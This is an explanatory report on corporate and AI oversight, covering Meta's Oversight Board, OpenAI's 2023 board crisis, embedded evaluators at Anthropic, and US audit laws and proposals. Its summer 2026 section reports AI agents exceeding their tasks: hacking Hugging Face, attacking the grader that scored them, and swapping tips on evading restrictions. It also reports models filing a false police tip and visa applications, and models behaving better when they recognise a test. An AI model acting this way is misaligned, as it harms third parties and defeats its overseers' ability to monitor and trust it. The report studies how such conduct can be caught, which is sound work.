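Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave much more protection to its Oversight Board, which has reviewed decisions to remove or keep posts since 2020. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it can't cut off the board's existing funds over an unwelcome ruling, though it can decline to add more. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members, but the board has since had a large part in selecting new members.

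The Oversight Board's rulings on individual cases are binding, as its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains. In one 2026 case, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video, reportedly made with AI, that impersonated a woman in a sexualised way. But the board can hear only a tiny share of appeals. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 and decided about 50 cases.

The Oversight Board's recommendations could affect many more people because they concern the rules and software that Meta applies to billions of users. However, Meta doesn't have to follow them. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives Meta's own account of the results. The company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. One led it to tell more users when it had removed their posts because a government reported them as illegal.

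Responding to a recommendation isn't the same as carrying it out. In an appendix, Meta gives the status of 89 recommendations that it tracked in the second half of 2025:

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

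Meta had completed half of the transparency recommendations but only about one in seven of the policy recommendations. Explaining a rule may be easier for Meta than changing one, although some of the policy recommendations may have been newer. Meta assigns these status labels itself, and the table covers only one half-year, so it doesn't show the board's overall success rate.

Meta's Oversight Board depends on the company for information. In 2021 the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Meta can also make major decisions without the board. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech. The board said in April that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

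The role of Meta's Oversight Board has grown somewhat. Meta asked the board for advice on expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, beyond the United States. For the first time, the company also let the board review how it disables whole accounts. In December 2025, Dawn reported that the board admitted to frustrations but credited itself with making Meta's platforms more transparent and accountable.

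### The board that dismissed a chief executive

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a board with far more formal power. The company was controlled by a non-profit whose directors owed their duty to its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 they removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make the removal last. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

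Helen Toner, one of those three, later said that Altman had withheld information and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

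The old directors had given employees almost no explanation. The directors might have kept more support if they had published specific examples of what Altman had concealed, though the employees might have sided with him anyway, given the money at stake. Either way, the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board much less power when the staff can all leave with that executive for a richer company.

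### What went with influence

| | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on AI | Advise on police technology | Rule on posts and advise on policy | Govern the company |
| Who chose the members? | Google | Axon | Meta at first, now largely the board and its trustees | The existing directors |
| Who paid for it? | Google | Axon | A trust that Meta funds | OpenAI |
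| Access | Never tested | What Axon shared | What Meta supplies on request | Directors' legal rights, but reliant on executives |
| Binding power | None | None | Individual cases | Could dismiss the chief executive |
| Outcome | Closed before meeting | Stopped face recognition for years, then lost most members | Wins cases and some policy changes | Its decision lasted five days |

Binding power seems to help most when the decision is small enough for the company to accept. Meta can restore or delete a post with almost no harm to its business, whereas OpenAI's staff and main investor saw losing Altman as a threat to the whole company. Axon's board had no binding power, yet it won an important argument because it published its reasons and gave its advice before the company had a product to sell.

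Independent funding protected Meta's board from being dissolved like Google's council, but it didn't give the board a say in the company's largest policy changes. Ethics staff inside companies had more influence when they were involved early and had the backing of someone who could say no, usually an executive or a lawyer. They also gained power during public crises, when executives briefly feared bad publicity more than delay.

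The evidence for these patterns comes from four boards, a handful of reported vetoes and interviews mostly with people on one side of the argument. The boards also differed in nearly every respect. Meta's has lasted longest, but it has secure funding, binding rulings and a narrow scope, and nobody can say which of these explains why it has lasted.

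## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested those models shortly before release and saw little of how the companies built and used them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to internal safety teams and outside auditors.

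### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet.

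According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, OpenAI reported this breach itself but had kept quiet about an earlier one until researchers found it. In the earlier breach, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions.

Fortune reported in October that one of Anthropic's models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay that the police called unacceptable.

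These failures need different remedies. More monitoring, by insiders or outsiders, could have caught the false tip sooner, but it would not have made OpenAI tell anyone about the wiki. That would have required a legal duty to report or an outsider with a right to publish. In October METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Some employees have taken their concerns directly to the public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Several current Anthropic employees, including a safety lead, publicly supported Coxon. Their warnings drew a lot of attention, but regulators can't tell from a general warning which safeguard is failing, and employees usually can't publish the internal documents that would show it.

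### The limits of testing finished models

Since 2024, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some frontier models before release, with the companies' consent. These tests can find faults that a company's own staff missed. In 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI had no reason to keep those flaws, so the example doesn't show how a company would respond to a finding that threatened a launch.

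Companies also control the conditions of such tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers have limited what evaluators could learn about a model and given them very little time.

Even a generous test of a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and during that time a model with harmful aims could interfere with its successor's training.

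A test of the model can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Some models can also recognise a test, so they may behave better in it than elsewhere.

Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its point about timing is hard to dispute. Raji and colleagues made the same point in 2020 when they argued for having employees audit a product while others are still building it.

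### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of "embedded evaluators" ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Nolan reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

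Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The plan is meant to give one overseer both an insider's knowledge and an outsider's motives. It does less to give evaluators power. Amodei describes their job as verifying, assessing and reporting, so their influence would come mostly from what they publish.

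Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fits their access better than their independence, because a bank supervisor works for the state and can't be removed by the bank, while Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. A law could require the company to admit evaluators, but they would have a bank supervisor's independence only if the law also kept the company from choosing them.

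The first team, six METR employees, started in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they had company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some of its safety information could help malicious people or competitors, so it would show the information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and what evidence they could. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture.

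### What METR could publish

On 5 November, METR published its first results from a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because when a company's models help build their successors, the company may improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

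METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This arrangement is much better than the non-disclosure agreement around HireVue's audit, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

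Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If a report explained how to speed up AI research, competitors could use it to accelerate the work Amodei wants the industry to slow down. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what to redact. It could show the full evidence privately to a second evaluator or a government agency, who could check METR's interpretation.

The second document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

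If an employee had raised the same doubt, people outside the company might never have heard about it. But the review came out 16 weeks after the date it concerned, and leading AI companies now release a model about every two months. An evaluator working inside the company could raise such a doubt with managers much sooner, though the public would still have to wait for the report.

### Capture, payment and scarce expertise

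Kalkar and colleagues cite a report in which the Center for Democracy & Technology found that many evaluators already share social circles and views about AI risk with employees of the companies they evaluate. The Center warns of a "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same problems, even though nobody is deliberately hiding anything. Embedded evaluators will probably be more exposed to this than evaluators who visit for a week, because people who share an office for months tend to become friends.

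Rotating the evaluators might reduce this risk, but knowledge is usually lost when evaluators change, and few people could replace them. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends during training to have the aims its developers want. Most people who know this well have worked at or with a frontier company.

Repeatable tests would help, because a second team could check a result without trusting the first. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point when METR's team started, and said that expertise matters as well as access. But a second team can't rerun an interview or an assessment of a company's culture in the same way.

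Payment for outside evaluators is a more familiar problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

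Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, while a small non-profit might not be. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to do this with Anthropic's models. An evaluation that put customers off those models could therefore reduce Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

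The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when someone else chooses and pays them and rechecks their work. Kalkar and colleagues add the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Anthropic has offered its evaluators unusual access, but it still chooses them.

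In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to companies setting the terms at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. On this view, even an honest chief executive is the wrong person to design the company's own oversight.

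The best reply is that somebody had to go first, since no law yet required evaluators of this kind. METR's reports now give lawmakers a real example of what redaction does. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for a law on frontier AI, with audits and embedded evaluators among its five principles. Anthropic has a say in that law, like any other company, but it wouldn't make the final decision.

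### The White House accord

The accord covers more companies than Anthropic's scheme but commits them to less. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. The accord is known both as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Each company committed to adopt technical controls on its models, have an internal team monitor the models' safety, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review compliance. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes this as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord contains no penalties for a company that breaks its commitments.

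It also contained no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

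The structure is sensible and resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. The deadlines let the public see whether each company has taken the easier steps. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that starts work next summer.

The companies will also write the standards, a month after they hire the auditors. An auditor may therefore check only whether a company follows rules it chose itself. Auditors of large platforms have a similar problem under Europe's Digital Services Act, but there a regulator receives their reports and can impose fines.

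The task force has put some pressure on companies. Its first action came after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A government that buys a lot of software can put pressure on a company without a specific law, but it can also lose interest in doing so.

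### State laws and a federal bill

American states have gone further than the White House, but only one of the new state laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe requires frontier companies to be audited. Several of the measures rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed or state-designated outside bodies that check AI systems against set criteria.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Must anyone be audited? |
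|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 | Yes, large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs, by 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Creates a pilot with up to five state-approved IVOs | No |
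| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026, not passed | Would require assessments every six months by federally licensed IVOs | Yes, the largest frontier developers |

The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but it names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. California is creating such an authority but does not require anyone to hire the independent verification organizations (IVOs) it designates. The two laws might complement each other if companies in Illinois chose IVOs that California had vetted as their auditors.

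A yearly audit is also infrequent for this industry. If a company releases a model every two months, an auditor who tests only one a year would have nothing to report about the other five. An audit of the company's procedures would stay useful for longer, if staff follow the same procedures for each release.

In Connecticut, a company that volunteers for an audit and passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This may attract companies that would otherwise avoid an audit, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient approved IVO. How rigorous the audits are therefore depends heavily on how carefully the state chooses and supervises the IVOs.

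The FRONTIER AI Act has support from both parties, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI license IVOs and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection could stop companies from threatening to sue their evaluators, as Facebook and Instagram threatened outside researchers, but it could also leave people without a legal remedy against an evaluator who was merely careless.

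Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the leaked text as a variation on the FRONTIER AI Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. A federal law could, for example, replace Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

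### A fund that companies pay into but don't control

To separate payment from control, Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay fees into a common fund, which an administrator would use to hire IVOs. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kinds of work, so that a specialist in classroom software wouldn't automatically qualify to evaluate a model's hacking skills.

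Drug companies already pay for oversight in roughly this way. Since 1992 their fees have helped fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, but a drug company can't choose a different regulator.

An assignment would work as follows:

1. IVOs submit plans that state what they would test, how they would do it and what information they need.
2. A committee rejects plans that aren't good enough, and compares prices only among the rest.
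3. The company may object to the chosen IVO because of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but may not pick another.
4. The fund pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, whatever it finds.

The IVO would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for other evaluators to repeat some tests, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto this. The overseeing body would also inspect a mix of randomly selected and high-risk evaluations, and could withdraw an IVO's status after serious or repeated failures.

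Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee assign IVOs to companies. This draws more on financial auditing than on the Gujarat study, in which researchers assigned auditors at random. Unlike random assignment, a committee can match an IVO's skills to a difficult job. But because its members use their judgment, companies can lobby them. To limit this, Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest, and would give companies no vote.

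The fund would also pay for training to address the shortage of evaluators. Evaluators would need a professional certificate, and testing bodies could slip simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do, to see how well they perform when they don't know they are being tested. Evaluators could not evaluate a company if they or their close relatives owned shares in it. IVOs could not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, which would rule out the most obvious conflict between auditing and consulting. The proposal has no equally clear remedy for evaluators who share a company's outlook, a problem Kalkar and colleagues leave to further research.

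Most of these institutions don't exist yet, and companies have little reason to create them voluntarily, since they would have to pay for them while giving up control. The plan therefore needs a law. All four of its proponents belong to an organisation that promotes independent evaluation, a field that would grow considerably if lawmakers adopted the plan.

### Settling disputes and publishing results

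Suppose an IVO asks for records of how a company's agents behaved during internal use, and the company refuses because the records contain trade secrets. Under the proposal, the company would have to suggest an alternative, such as letting the IVO read the records on the company's premises. If the two sides still disagreed, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself what to redact.

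Some information may be missing whatever the arbitrator decides, perhaps because nobody recorded it. The IVO could then report that it did not have enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Without this option, a company might pass by withholding the records that would have made it fail.

The company could correct a fault and have the IVO test again, or explain why it disagreed with the finding. Disputes would then go to other qualified evaluators who had no part in the original work. Any remaining disagreement would stay on the record.

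Kalkar and colleagues would then give different readers different versions of the results:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that oversees IVOs | The full report |
| Regulators and courts, when something needs correcting | The full report |
| People who settle a dispute | The parts that concern the dispute |
| An organisation that uses another company's model | Findings about its own use, without the developer's secrets |
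| Standards bodies and lawmakers | Anonymous results from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations |

Under this system, a regulator could see the evidence behind a conclusion even when the public couldn't, which would address the main weakness of METR's redacted report. But the public would still receive the least information. If the public statements were vague and the detailed results anonymous, outsiders couldn't expose a weak evaluation, as they did with New York's hiring audits, or compare named companies, as *Gender Shades* did.

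### Everyday uses of frontier models

The Illinois law, the FRONTIER AI Act and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act all focus on catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic's draft bill would have the government act only on an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The potential harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither Michigan's false fraud accusations nor a hiring program that rejected thousands of people because of their age would have qualified.

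Suppose the benefits office in the invented city starts using a frontier model to summarise claimants' letters. An audit of the model's developer might establish that the model won't help anyone build a weapon, but it wouldn't reveal that the summaries often leave out the sentence where a claimant explains that the "second address" is a hospital. To find that fault, an evaluator would have to compare real letters with the model's summaries and watch how caseworkers use them.

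Kalkar and colleagues therefore want IVOs to evaluate particular uses as well as models. A model may need no independent evaluation when it drafts emails but may need one when it screens job applicants. Lawmakers would decide which uses require evaluation, based on factors such as how severe the harm could be and whether it could be reversed. A favourable result would apply only to the version and setting the IVO had examined.

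There is a good argument for starting with catastrophic risks instead. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a small number of evaluators can cover them, and compensation cannot undo the harm of a biological attack. By contrast, 91 percent of North American organisations in one survey used AI for at least one business function. Evaluators could never examine them all, and trying to might produce the kind of cheap, superficial audits that New York got.

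The two kinds of work compete less than this suggests, because they need different people. A specialist in biological weapons has no particular skill at judging a summary of a benefits claim, though a former caseworker might be very good at it. But both would compete for money from the same fund, and frontier companies might object to paying for evaluations of what their customers do.

Evaluators of everyday uses also need information from two organisations. The benefits office knows how caseworkers use the summaries, but only the model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share that information with the IVO under security rules, even when the IVO is evaluating another organisation's product. Without this requirement, the evaluator could lack usable data, as Michigan's auditor did.
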